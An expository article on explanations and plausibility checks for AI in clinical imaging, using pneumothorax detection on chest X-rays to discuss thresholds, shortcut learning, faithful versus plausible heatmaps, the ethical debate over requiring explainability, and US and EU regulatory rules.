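# Plausibility checks and explanations for AI in clinical imaging: what is required and what they can show

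## What counts as a plausibility check or an explanation in imaging AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems for clinical imaging take an X-ray, scan, mammogram or skin photograph and give a clinician a suspected finding, an organ outline, a draft report or a risk estimate to act on. Most are deep neural networks, which learn from many labelled images. Nobody writes down the rules they end up following, so a clinician cannot simply look up the reasons for an output.

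People who worry about AI in clinical imaging usually ask for an explanation, a plausibility check, or both. An *explanation* is anything that accompanies an output to convey why the system produced it, such as a heatmap or a written reason. A *plausibility check* is a test, by a person or by software, of whether an output or its explanation fits what clinicians know about anatomy, disease and the patient. Either can exist without the other. A radiologist can reject a score that has no explanation because it is implausible for that patient, and a system can display a heatmap that nobody checks.

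### One X-ray, from image to decision

A patient arrives at an emergency department with sudden chest pain. The doctor suspects a pneumothorax, in which air enters the space between the lung and the chest wall and the lung partly collapses. The condition can become life-threatening, and doctors often treat it by inserting a tube, called a chest drain, to let the air out. A radiographer takes a chest X-ray, the image goes into the hospital's picture archive, and the AI software analyses it, usually within seconds.

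Rudolph, Huemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis*, studied one such system at a university hospital in Munich. It rescales each image to a standard size, passes it through a neural network and returns a score for pneumothorax. The score looks like a probability but may not be one. Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, tested prototype detectors at the same hospital and described the detectors' 0-to-1 scores as uncalibrated, so a score of 0.2 does not mean that 20% of patients with that score have a pneumothorax.

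Someone has to choose a threshold to turn the score into an alert. The manufacturer of the Munich system had set it at 0.208, so an X-ray that scores 0.15 raises no alert. Rudolph and colleagues also tried 0.079, at which the same X-ray does raise one. In a sample of 200 inpatients, the software detected 24 of 25 pneumothorax cases (96%) at the lower threshold, compared with 19 (76%) at the manufacturer's. The lower threshold also produced many more false alarms. Across all 11,900 inpatient X-rays from one year, the share with an alert rose from 12.4% to 33.5%. Whether the software flags a patient therefore depends partly on the threshold, which a heatmap of the image does not show.

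Products differ in what they show the clinician. The US medical device regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2026), cleared CXRDetectAI in July 2026. It tags each X-ray "critical" or "routine" in the radiologist's worklist and puts no mark on the original image. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca, 2026) describes a Turkish product, hChestXR, which shows a coloured box around the suspect region with a score from 1 to 100 and highlights scores of 50 and above. With either tool, a clinician still has to read the X-ray and then accept the alert, dismiss it or order a CT scan to check.

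### Counting right and wrong alerts

The maker of CXRDetectAI tested it on 839 X-rays. The percentages in the FDA document imply these counts for pneumothorax:

| | Pneumothorax | No pneumothorax | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 185 | 21 | 206 |
| No alert | 5 | 628 | 633 |
| Total | 190 | 649 | 839 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags, here 185 of 190 (97.4%). *Specificity* is the share of patients without the condition whom the tool does not flag, here 628 of 649 (96.8%). *Positive predictive value* is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, here 185 of 206 (about 90%).

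The last figure, the positive predictive value, matters most to a radiologist looking at an alert, but it is also the least likely to hold in other settings. Almost a quarter of the test X-rays showed a pneumothorax, far more than in most clinics. If only 2% of patients had one, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, 10,000 X-rays would yield about 195 true alerts and 317 false ones, and the positive predictive value would fall to 38%. *Evaluation of the clinical performance of an AI-based application* reports similarly low values for another commercial tool. In a group where 2.0% had a pneumothorax, only 23% to 31% of the tool's alerts were right, depending on the cut-off.

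A tool with a narrower task can do better. In *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025) ran a system silently in a network of 12 American hospitals to look only for unexpected pneumothoraces that needed urgent attention. It flagged 78 of 97,651 radiographs, and radiologists recorded a pneumothorax in their final reports for 56 of the 78 (72%).

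### Forms of explanation

Aktas, Durak and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, survey the forms an explanation can take for readers who are radiologists rather than programmers. For the chest X-ray, the main ones would look like this:

- A *saliency map* is a heatmap laid over the image to mark the regions that most influenced the output. One common method computes it by tracing the network's calculations backwards from the answer.
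- A box or outline marks where the suspected air lies.
- Similar past cases are earlier X-rays, with known diagnoses, that resemble the new one.
- Named clinical features are signs a radiologist would recognise, such as a visible edge of the collapsed lung.
- An altered image, or counterfactual, shows how the X-ray would have to differ for the software to give the opposite answer, perhaps with the lung edge back against the ribs.
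- Written reasons are sentences in ordinary medical language, which newer systems can generate along with their findings.

The box differs from the other items on this list. Rudolph and colleagues' system learned to locate and classify findings in a single training process, so the box is as much a part of its answer as the score is. The box shows the radiologist where to look, but not what in that region drove the score. An uncertainty estimate indicates how far to rely on an output, without giving a reason for that output.

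A saliency map is usually a *post hoc explanation*, which software computes after the fact for a model that was not designed to be understood. An *interpretable model* is designed so that people can follow its steps, for example by having it score named clinical features and then combine the scores.

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one output, such as the alert for the patient with chest pain, while a global one concerns how the model behaves in general. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues, 2022) divides explanations of either kind into evidence taken from the model and a person's interpretation of that evidence. For example, the bright patch on a heatmap is evidence, and "the software found air at the top of the lung" is an interpretation, which may be wrong even when the patch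 is in the right place.

Global questions can reveal problems that are not visible in a single case. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) trained a pneumothorax classifier and compared its performance on patients with and without chest drains. They used the AUC, the probability that a random X-ray with the disease scores higher than a random one without it, where 0.5 is chance. The AUC was 0.85 when all the pneumothorax patients had drains and 0.77 when none did. Drains are a treatment, so most patients who still need a diagnosis do not have a drain yet. Researchers call a feature like the drain a *shortcut* because it predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease.

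### What a check is aimed at

A plausibility check may concern the input, the output or the explanation. An input check tests whether the software has received the kind of image it was built for. CXRDetectAI accepts frontal chest X-rays of adults, so a side view or an X-ray of a child should stop the process before any score appears. An output check tests whether the finding fits the image and the patient. An outline of air that extends beyond the rib cage would fail this check, as would an alert for a patient whose CT scan, taken minutes earlier, shows both lungs fully expanded. A check on the explanation might test whether the heatmap falls on the lung or on a drain. Software can do some of these checks, but clinicians mostly have to check the explanation themselves.

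Passing one check doesn't make the others unnecessary. The AI can give a wrong score to a good X-ray, and a false alarm can come with a heatmap that highlights a plausible area.

### Plausible, faithful, correct

Suppose software flags a patient's X-ray and displays a heatmap. The heatmap is *plausible* if it agrees with what a competent clinician would expect, whether or not it reflects what the model used. It is *faithful* if it matches what the model used to reach its output, which researchers at the FDA call fidelity. The software's output is *correct* if it agrees with the reference standard, which is the best available judgment of the patient's condition, such as one based on a biopsy, follow-up or a panel of experts.

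Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) gave the classic statement of the first two terms in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper on language software. They took the terms from earlier work and argued that researchers kept confusing them. They call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it reflects the model's real reasoning process. Chest drains show how an explanation can have one property without the other.

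Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, deliberately produced a model that used chest drains as a shortcut for detecting pneumothorax. They trained a standard network on data in which three quarters of the pneumothorax patients had drains and three quarters of the others did not. Its AUC was 0.995 on test X-rays where drain and disease went together, but 0.23 on those where they did not. This is much worse than guessing, because the model usually ranked a patient with a drain and no pneumothorax above a patient with a pneumothorax and no drain. Classifiers built on foundation models, large networks that others have already trained on vast image collections, learned the same shortcut. Because the training data were deliberately skewed, these results show what can go wrong but are a poor guide to how often it happens in products. Rueckel and colleagues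 weakened the effect of drains by training on X-rays in which annotators had outlined the pneumothorax itself.

Suppose that model flags a patient who has both a drain and a pneumothorax, and the heatmap highlights the drain. The output is correct and the heatmap is faithful, but no radiologist would find the drain a plausible reason for the diagnosis. A few days later, the lung has re-expanded but the drain is still in place. The model flags the new X-ray with the same heatmap, which is just as faithful, but the output is now wrong.

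A different heatmap method might highlight the top of the lung, where air tends to collect, although the score still came from the drain. That explanation is plausible but unfaithful, and Aktas and colleagues consider this the more worrying mismatch because it looks exactly like a good explanation. A model can also respond to the right kind of evidence and still be wrong. For example, a fold of skin can cast a line that resembles the edge of a collapsed lung. If the model relied on that line and the heatmap marks it, the explanation is faithful and many radiologists would find it plausible, even though a CT scan shows no pneumothorax.

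Clinicians can judge an explanation's plausibility by looking at it, since plausibility depends on their own expectations. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that nobody can judge faithfulness that way, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. In their view, a heatmap is a claim about which parts of the input mattered, and it should be tested. One test is to erase the parts marked as important and see whether the output changes. A heatmap that highlights the top of the lung fails this test if covering that region leaves the score unchanged while covering the chest drain makes it drop sharply. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation of a complex model is completely faithful, and want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness instead of passing or failing a method.

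An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights sensible-looking words when its answer is right and punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it because the highlighted punctuation would alert them to wrong answers, but the highlighting would reveal nothing about how the system reached its answers. The same would be true of a heatmap that moved to the edge of the X-ray whenever the software was wrong.

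Correctness depends on the chosen reference. Three radiologists supplied the reference verdicts for CXRDetectAI. In *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, Nakamura, Wada and colleagues (2026) compared another product's results with CT scans. A pneumothorax too faint for anyone to see on the X-ray would probably count as absent in the first test, and as a miss in the second if the software did not flag it.

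### Outputs that a clinician can check by looking

How much an explanation adds depends on the kind of output, as Neri, Aghakhanyan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explainable AI in radiology*, a white paper from Italy's professional society for radiologists. When software outlines an organ or marks a lesion, the radiologist can inspect and correct the result before signing the report, so the lack of an explanation may be a marginal problem. But when software combines several kinds of medical information to predict the course of a disease or suggest a treatment, Neri and colleagues doubt that radiologists could critically assess the output unaided, and they consider an explanation necessary.

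The division is sound, with two qualifications. First, a radiologist can catch a false alarm by looking at the mark, but can find a lesion the software missed only by reading the whole image. Second, what can be checked by looking depends on who is looking. Cırıl and colleagues showed 231 emergency physicians in Türkiye five X-rays each, all with subtle, CT-confirmed pneumothoraces. In 339 of the 1,155 readings, the physician initially answered that there was no pneumothorax. After the software drew its box, the physicians ordered a CT scan in 211 of those 339 readings. CT gave them a way to check the box when they had not found the pneumothorax themselves, but the study included no case in which the box was wrong.

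A radiologist cannot check a malignancy score just by looking at the image. The radiologist can see that the software has marked a real lung nodule, but finding out whether it is cancer may take a biopsy or months of follow-up. A five-year risk of breast cancer computed from a normal-looking mammogram is even harder to check, because there is no lesion to find and the outcome is in the future. Even once it is known, one woman's outcome is little evidence of whether her risk estimate was right. If the software gives her a 4% risk and she develops cancer, the estimate may still have been right. Checking it requires the records of many women with similar scores, to see whether about 4 in 100 of them developed cancer.

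## Should clinical imaging AI have to explain itself?

A radiologist cannot check a predicted five-year cancer risk by looking at the mammogram, so it is natural to want reasons for the prediction. Some medical bodies, including the American Medical Association, want makers of clinical AI to provide them. Philosophers, lawyers and doctors have argued for years about whether this should be required. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 publications from 25 journals and found neither a consensus nor a trend towards one. It concludes that the arguments rule out unexplained AI that makes decisions by itself, but not unexplained AI that advises a clinician.

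The dispute is over whether to require an explanation, so that hospitals or regulators would reject a tool without one even if it performs well in testing. Hardly anyone would refuse a sound explanation that had no drawbacks.

### Catching errors in a single patient

In *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020) argue that clinical AI should have to explain its outputs, partly because clinicians need to catch errors. They reason that even a validated system makes some errors, and that validation gives an error rate for a group of patients, whereas the clinician must decide whether to believe the output for one patient. They add that a clinician who can see which features drove an output can judge whether those features make medical sense. They conclude that clinicians need explanations as well as validation.

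Amann and colleagues distinguish two levels of explainability, which correspond to global and local explanations. Laboratory tests reach only the first, because people understand the chemistry behind a blood test in general but cannot explain an individual result. Doctors use the tests anyway. Amann and colleagues think the first level may be enough for some uses of AI, depending on the risk, but that others will regularly need the second.

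They also acknowledge that explanations help mostly with systematic errors, such as those a system makes on kinds of patients who were rare in its training data. Explanations help much less with random errors, which can come from noise in the data. If the clinician agrees with a random error, probably nobody will notice it.

In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue against the third premise. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) summarises their view that explanations can help people study a model's overall behaviour but cannot support decisions about individual patients. Users too often cannot tell whether an individual explanation is sensible, so they fall back on intuition.

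Cinà and colleagues defend explanations but accept much of this objection for images. A single pixel means nothing by itself. When a heatmap covers a kidney, the clinician recognises the kidney but cannot know whether the model responded to it or to something else in the same place. Entries in a health record do have their own meaning, so if software marks a patient's glucose and body mass index as the reasons for a risk score, a doctor can consider whether they are good reasons. The argument from errors is therefore weaker for images than for records, at least when the explanation is a heatmap. The objection would mostly not apply to an explanation in named clinical features, if that explanation were faithful.

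### Answering for the decision

Doctors must be able to justify their decisions to patients and sometimes to courts. To do that, they must understand the grounds for each decision. It seems to follow that they cannot properly act on an unexplained AI output.

The problem is sharpest when the doctor and the software disagree. Amann and colleagues, drawing on work by Grote and Berens, warn that doctors may practice "defensive medicine" by following the software to avoid blame. According to a publication that Blackman and Veerapen quote, following the software could also fail as a defense in court, because a doctor who says the output seemed reasonable will be told that the patient's injury proves it was not.

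Blackman and Veerapen reply that doctors have to justify how they reach a decision, and that good decisions sometimes turn out badly. A doctor who weighs an AI output against the rest of the evidence can defend that process without knowing how the tool works. Blackman and Veerapen compare the output to clinical practice guidelines, which doctors use routinely even though about half of the recommendations rest on expert opinion alone. They reject the more common comparison with MRI scanners because the radiologists who read the scans understand the physics. It is less clear how courts will see the matter. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer*, a review, describes the division of responsibility for harm from AI-supported diagnosis as still not fully settled.

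The reply works only if the doctor has other evidence to weigh. *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022) examines a case where there was little. Software in Copenhagen analyses emergency calls and alerts the dispatcher to a possible cardiac arrest. On its own, it was faster and more sensitive than the dispatchers, who recognise about 75% of cases. Yet in a randomised trial, dispatchers who received the alerts did not recognise a significantly larger share of cardiac arrests than those who did not receive them. The software raised many false alarms and did not show what in a call had triggered an alert. The researchers argue that such a dispatcher can only obey or ignore the alert, so the software does not really support a decision.

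That slightly understates the dispatchers' options, since their protocol told them to ask the caller again whether the patient was conscious and breathing. Nor did the trial test whether explanations would have helped. But the case does show that explanations have the most to offer people who can't easily check the AI's output another way. A radiologist who doubts a pneumothorax alert can order a CT scan, but there is no comparable test for a five-year cancer risk. A doctor in a poorly equipped clinic may have neither a scanner nor a colleague to ask. *Beyond the algorithm*, a review of AI ethics in radiology and oncology, reports Ahmed's argument that opaque models are more dangerous in such clinics.

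### Consent and objection

Patients can give proper consent only if they understand what they are agreeing to, including any part AI played in recommending it. They also cannot object to reasons that nobody can state. On this argument, patients are owed an explanation. Amann and colleagues add that a system designed to maximise survival may serve a patient badly if that patient cares more about reducing suffering, and that if the system is opaque, the patient has no way to find this out.

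The usual reply is that consent has never required patients to understand mechanisms, only to know the risks and benefits. Blackman and Veerapen point to diagnoses that have no known cause or that doctors reach by ruling out everything else. They cite an estimate that as many as two in three patients have a symptom for which doctors can offer no biological cause. They found no discussion in the literature of whether such patients can give informed consent, and they suspect a double standard.

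*The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* (Ploug and Holm, 2025) considers explanations from the patient's side and still finds current ones inadequate. It lists questions a patient might reasonably ask: which alternatives did you consider, how good is the AI, why did you follow its advice, who developed it, and do they have a conflict of interest? A list of influential features answers few of these. A patient surprised by a diagnosis wants to know why they have this disease rather than the one a neighbour had with the same symptoms, but AI systems often give no reason for ruling out the alternatives. A patient who suspects a mistake may need a way to contest the result, such as a second opinion, more than an explanation.

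The argument from consent is a good reason to tell patients that AI was involved, how well it performs and how to challenge its result, but a much weaker reason to require a technical explanation of each output.

### Shortcuts and human control

Another argument for requiring makers to produce explanations is that some models do well for the wrong reasons. If the test images contain the same shortcut as the training images, testing will not reveal it. An explanation might reveal it by marking a chest drain or a label on the film. Amann and colleagues give the example of a model from Mount Sinai hospital in New York that seemed to pick out high-risk patients from their X-rays, but had learned to recognise the X-ray machine the hospital used for patients in intensive care.

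The example also supports the reply. According to Amann and colleagues, the model's performance fell sharply outside Mount Sinai, so testing at a second hospital would have exposed the problem. The comparison of patients with and without chest drains, described earlier, also exposed a shortcut using only performance figures. Explanations can make finding shortcuts cheaper, because developers can use them before any trial begins. But this is a reason for developers to have explanations, and developers can work with more complicated ones than a radiologist could use.

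Cinà and colleagues worry more broadly about software that can spread quickly to many hospitals, may treat some groups of patients worse than others, and can become less reliable when its input changes. Trials can show that a tool works, but they do not give clinicians a way to engage with it. If clinicians merely carry out what the tools recommend, people gradually lose control of care, even if the tools are well validated.

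Blackman and Veerapen answer that keeping a human in charge is a separate matter from explaining outputs. A clinician who may overrule an unexplained output has more control than one who must obey an explained output. They are right about authority, but Cinà and colleagues need to show that explanations help clinicians use that authority well, and only experiments can settle that. Despite their paper's title, Cinà and colleagues do not call for explanations to be mandatory. They think explanation techniques may not be mature enough for hard requirements, and suggest that regulators permit the techniques and ask makers to justify the one they chose.

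### Medicine without known mechanisms

London (2019) gave the most influential argument against a requirement in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, which Blackman and Veerapen quote at length. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Doctors often do not know why a treatment works, and their theories about the mechanism are sometimes wrong.
2. Rigorous testing is often a better guide to what works than those theories.
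3. Less accurate tests lead to avoidable illness and death.
4. So accuracy should come before explainability when the two conflict.

The history of medicine supports the first two premises. Doctors long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic surgery because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that this belief was false. McCoy and colleagues, whom Blackman and Veerapen also quote, add that doctors prescribe paracetamol, metformin and many antidepressants without a full account of how they work.

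In *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) defend a related position called reliabilism. It holds that a belief can be justified because it comes from a process that usually yields true beliefs, even if the believer does not understand the process. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, cite them for the point that information about a system's reliability can help a clinician justify accepting or overriding its output, at least in some situations. According to the editorial *Data-intensive medicine and healthcare*, Pierce and colleagues similarly hold that accuracy is enough for daily practice and that the best reason to seek explanations is to improve future care.

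The main difficulty for all these authors is that a tool is reliable only for some patients and in some conditions. A good test record justifies trust in cases like the ones tested, but the doctor may not know whether the current patient's case is like them. How serious this is depends on how closely AI resembles a drug.

### How far the comparison with drugs goes

The comparison with drugs holds well for the kind of evidence that matters. In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues observe that many physicians know little about the trials behind the drugs they prescribe, and trust those drugs because the FDA approved them and other experts scrutinise them. Evidence from outcomes can support an AI tool in the same way, and a plausible explanation of how the tool works cannot replace that evidence.

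Blackman and Veerapen quote an objection to comparing AI with drugs: researchers often expect a drug's effect to carry over from the trial to ordinary practice, whereas an AI model can fail at another hospital in the same city. One model for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed expert ophthalmologists during its development, but poor lighting at a hospital in Thailand led to many images that it could not grade. Blackman and Veerapen reply that this is a fault in the model or its training data, which open reporting of its development would reveal. They add that an explanation can seem rational even when the model's answer is wrong.

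One argument in the same exchange is that a doctor considering lithium knows which factors go into the decision and can withhold it if the trials included few people of the patient's age or ethnicity. Blackman and Veerapen answer that a doctor can also compare the patient with an AI tool's training data. The doctor can do this only if the maker publishes a description of those data.

Software updates also strain the comparison with drugs. A tablet's ingredients stay the same from year to year, but a developer can retrain a model after its trial, and the trial is then evidence about a different version. Ploug and Holm note that a locked model, one whose learning function is off, always gives the same output for the same input. In that respect, a locked model is like a drug. Amann and colleagues complain in their 2022 paper that the approval process for medical devices suits tools that rarely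 change and does not allow rapid amendments after retraining.

Diagnostic software also differs from a drug because it helps patients only if clinicians respond to it well. The Copenhagen trial shows that a sensitive system can make no measurable difference to the people using it. Babic and colleagues therefore want regulators to ask how a device performs when its intended users operate it, with well-designed clinical trials for at least some higher-risk devices. They noted in 2021 that most AI devices had reached the US market by a route that usually required no clinical trial. The drug analogy is a weaker defence of those devices because it depends on trial evidence.

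Cinà and colleagues object to comparing AI with radiography machines and drugs. They point out that only specialists may operate radiography machines, because the machines can fail in ways that a knowledgeable user can control. They also argue that doctors' tolerance of some poorly understood drugs does not make poor understanding desirable.

Most of these difficulties are reasons for more testing at each new site, after each significant update, and with clinicians involved. An explanation would not establish that a retrained model still works in a new hospital. The objection about specialist machines comes closest to supporting a requirement for explanations, but it supports only a need to know when a tool fails, and a list of known weaknesses may convey that better than a heatmap.

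### "Ersatz understanding"

Babic and colleagues raise a different objection, which does not depend on the drug analogy. For many post hoc explanations, they write, a developer trains a black-box model on patient data and then trains a second, simpler algorithm to imitate its outputs, often only for inputs close to the one in question. The black box still makes the prediction, but the explanation comes from the simpler algorithm and may not reflect how the black box produced its output. The user is left with a false impression of understanding, which Babic and colleagues call "ersatz understanding".

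The paper lists several consequences. Changing a few pixels may produce a quite different explanation. An investigator looking into a mistake may follow the simple algorithm's reasons and miss the real cause. Users may interpret an explanation to fit what they already believed, and become overconfident. The paper concludes that regulators should not require explanations for approval, although researchers may still find them useful for generating hypotheses.

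Their account, in which a second algorithm imitates the first, does not fit every method, because some heatmaps come from tracing the network's own calculations. Such a heatmap may still not show what in the marked area mattered, so it can also give a false sense of understanding.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2019) makes the point about imitation more strongly. Hatherley and colleagues quote its argument that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, which nobody would then need. This shows that a useful explanation must leave something out, but not that everything it includes is false.

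Hatherley and colleagues base their defence on this gap. Human experts often explain their judgments in ways that do not match how they reached them, and others rely on those explanations anyway. They argue that doctors need *functional understanding*, which includes being able to predict how an output would change if the input changed. A simplified account can provide this, just as idealised scientific models help people understand the world without being literally true. They also cite an experiment in which radiologists identified lung lesions more accurately with heatmaps than with the AI output alone. They accept that explanations can be biased and encourage overconfidence, but say the same of human explanations and suggest remedies, such as making users record their own judgment before they see the software's output.

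An example from Hatherley and colleagues shows the limit of this defence. A manager rejects a proposed technical improvement, citing a lack of money. The money really is lacking, so the justification is good, but the manager is actually worried about their own role and would reject the proposal even if the money were available. Hatherley and colleagues grant that such insincere justifications cannot reliably guide action. A heatmap that marks the top of the lung when the score came from a chest drain has the same weakness, because a radiologist cannot learn from it that drains cause false alarms.

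The comparison with human experts is also less reassuring for images than it seems. Radiologists who misdescribe their own reasoning have still learned from the same anatomy as their colleagues, while a network may have learned from a chest drain visible in the image. An explanation can be useful without reproducing the model's reasoning, but to help with errors it has to depend on either what the model used or whether the output is right.

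### Interpretable models instead

Rudin proposes using interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. An interpretable model's explanation is the procedure that produces its output, so the explanation always matches how the model reached that output. Rudin also denies that deep networks are necessarily more accurate.

Blackman and Veerapen argue from mathematical optimisation. The explainable algorithms for a task are a subset of all the algorithms that could do it, so the best explainable one can at most equal the best overall. Requiring explainability can therefore never improve the best achievable performance and may reduce it. This is correct, but it doesn't establish how large the loss would be, which may be zero, or which algorithms developers will find. The argument also applies mainly to interpretable models, because adding a post hoc explanation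 leaves the original network and its accuracy unchanged. Babic and colleagues point out that developers might have to avoid networks that are hard to approximate, but only if regulators insisted on a minimum fidelity for such explanations.

How much accuracy an interpretable model loses probably depends on the data. Cinà and colleagues cite a stroke prediction model that matched the most accurate machine learning methods and was as easy to follow as an ordinary clinical score. Babic and colleagues agree that simple models can do well with a few meaningful entries from patient records, but expect them to lose accuracy with images. Their claim that requiring interpretability would mean giving up deep learning altogether is too strong, because Barnett and colleagues (2021), including Rudin, published an interpretable deep learning model that classifies breast masses on mammograms by comparing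 them with other cases.

In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) judges models by their purpose. In Grote's view, opacity is a problem because it may prevent people from ensuring that a model works beyond its original setting and from getting the best decisions from clinician and machine together. Grote compares post hoc explanation, reliabilism and interpretability by design, and finds the last most promising. This supports Rudin's preference for interpretable models, but only if those models work in new hospitals and clinicians use them well.

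Even Babic and colleagues would require interpretable models in some cases. Their example is a system that predicts kidney damage to decide which patients get one of a limited number of dialysis machines. Patients who are refused one are entitled to know the rules in advance, and Babic and colleagues would accept some loss of accuracy to make the procedure fair.

### Letting the task decide

A single rule for all clinical AI looks misguided if the dialysis system needs an explanation and an arrhythmia detector does not. Cinà and colleagues, who defend explanations, draw a similar contrast. They suggest that software that speeds up image reconstruction might not need an explanation, but software that predicts complications might, so that clinicians can evaluate the reasons for the risk.

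Mamalakis, de Vareilles and colleagues (2024), in *The Explanation Necessity for Healthcare AI*, try to turn this idea into a procedure that starts from how much experts disagree on the task. They measure agreement with kappa for classification and with the Dice coefficient, which measures how far two outlines overlap, for outlining a lesion. Both equal 1 when agreement is perfect, so subtracting either from 1 gives the amount of disagreement. They measure it among experts of equal experience, and again across people with different levels of experience, which they take as a test of how clear the protocol is.

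| Class of task | Disagreement among experts | Disagreement across experience levels | Explanation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-explainable | 0–0.05 | 0–0.10 | None |
| Semi-explainable | 0.06–0.15 | 0.11–0.20 | Of individual outputs |
| Non-explainable | 0.16–0.25 | 0.21–0.30 | Of individual outputs and the whole model |
| New-patterns discovery | 0.26–0.40 | 0.31–0.40 | Both, in most depth |

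If two radiologists' outlines of a pneumothorax have a Dice coefficient of 0.90, for example, their disagreement is 0.10, and the task belongs in the second class as long as the other measures also put it there. The last measure is the complexity of the data. Mamalakis and colleagues count X-rays, CT and MRI as low in complexity, which places them in the two classes that need least explanation, but Babic and colleagues treat image recognition as a prime example of massive complexity. The two groups seem to be counting different things, since an X-ray is a single type of data but contains a very large number of pixels.

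The proposal is usefully specific, but it was offered as a perspective and not tested on any data. Agreement among experts is also weak evidence of what a model has learned. Radiologists might agree almost perfectly about a set of obvious pneumothoraces while the model relies on the chest drains. The scheme requires the most explanation where experts disagree most, but in those cases clinicians have no shared standard for judging whether an explanation is sensible. When a model predicts five-year cancer risk from a normal-looking mammogram, there may be no expert readings to compare.

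In 2022, Amann and colleagues proposed assessing each system separately, based on whether sound explanations are technically feasible, how well validated they are, who will use them, how quickly the user must act and what role the system has in the decision. A 2020 paper led by Amann had called explainability a necessary requirement. The 2022 paper, written by a largely different group, warns against both laws that would make explainability compulsory and bans on particular types of algorithm.

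Their criteria are harder to apply than a table of thresholds, but they account for what other information the user has, which expert disagreement does not capture. By that standard, a box around a suspected pneumothorax needs little explanation in a hospital with a CT scanner and more in a clinic without one, even if the image, the model and the level of expert agreement are the same.

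## What do regulators and medical bodies require?

The law on clinical imaging AI mostly requires manufacturers to describe a device's purpose, test performance and limits. Few rules require anyone to explain why the software flagged a particular patient's X-ray. Those that do tend to exclude imaging software or apply only when no doctor is meaningfully involved in the decision. The American Medical Association (AMA) comes closest to calling for an explanation of every output, but its policies do not bind manufacturers.

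| Rule or policy | What someone should explain | To whom | One output or the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| US exemption for decision support (closed to image analysis) | The basis of the software's recommendations | Clinician | Both |
| FDA regulation for imaging triage software | How the algorithm works, its limits and its test results | FDA and, in less detail, the user | Device |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Abilities, limits and how to interpret outputs | Hospital or other user organisation | Device |
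| EU AI Act, Article 14 | What staff need to oversee the system | The people overseeing it | Both |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 (omits most imaging AI) | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Person affected | One decision |
| EU data protection law, Articles 15 and 22 | The logic of a fully automated decision | Person affected | One decision |
| UK National Commission's recommendations | When care involves AI, and a device's performance, limits and safety record | Patients, the public and users | Mostly the device |
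| AMA policy of 2025 | How the tool arrived at its output | A qualified person | One output |

### An exemption that imaging software cannot use

In the United States, some software escapes device regulation partly because it lets clinicians review the grounds for its advice. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 added section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section takes certain decision-support software out of the legal definition of a medical device, provided the software meets all four of these criteria:

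1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as an ECG machine.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives them recommendations, on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations.

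A maker of imaging AI cannot avoid FDA review by adding an explanation good enough to meet the fourth criterion, because software that analyses an image fails the first criterion whatever it shows the clinician.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency interprets the criteria, and Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces the version dated 29 January. In the guidance, "medical image" covers X-rays, CT, ultrasound and MRI as well as pathology and skin images. It also covers pictures taken for non-medical reasons if software analyses them for a medical purpose, such as a holiday photograph that an app checks for melanoma. Analysis includes enhancing an image, measuring something in it or locating a suspected nodule.

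The exemption therefore depends more on the software's input than on its purpose. A program that reads a woman's family history, genetic test result and earlier mammogram results from her record, and suggests more frequent screening, can be exempt. A program that estimates her cancer risk from the mammogram itself is a device. The guidance also treats a radiologist's written report and a summary of a legally marketed detection tool's findings as medical information. An exempt program could thus show a clinician exactly how it used an imaging tool's finding even if nobody could explain how the tool produced that finding.

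The FDA also describes what it thinks clinicians need to review a recommendation. Makers should state the software's intended use, users and patients, and specify the inputs and their quality. They should also describe in plain language the general method, the data behind it and the results of clinical studies, so that clinicians can judge whether those results apply to their own patients. For the individual patient, the output should give relevant details of the case and mention missing, corrupted or unexpected data. The FDA adds that it helps to show how the logic applied to that patient, for example by matching their data to the criteria in a guideline. It expects the background information even from complex or proprietary software, but these are recommendations, and a maker may satisfy the criterion in another way.

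Much of that list consists of study results, so the FDA's understanding of the "basis" of a recommendation includes validation as well as reasons. Innolitics' transcript also says that a recommendation should rest on information whose meaning the clinician can understand independently, which would be a problem for imaging AI even without the first criterion. A potassium level meets that standard, but a pixel does not. Cinà and colleagues drew the same distinction between health records and images.

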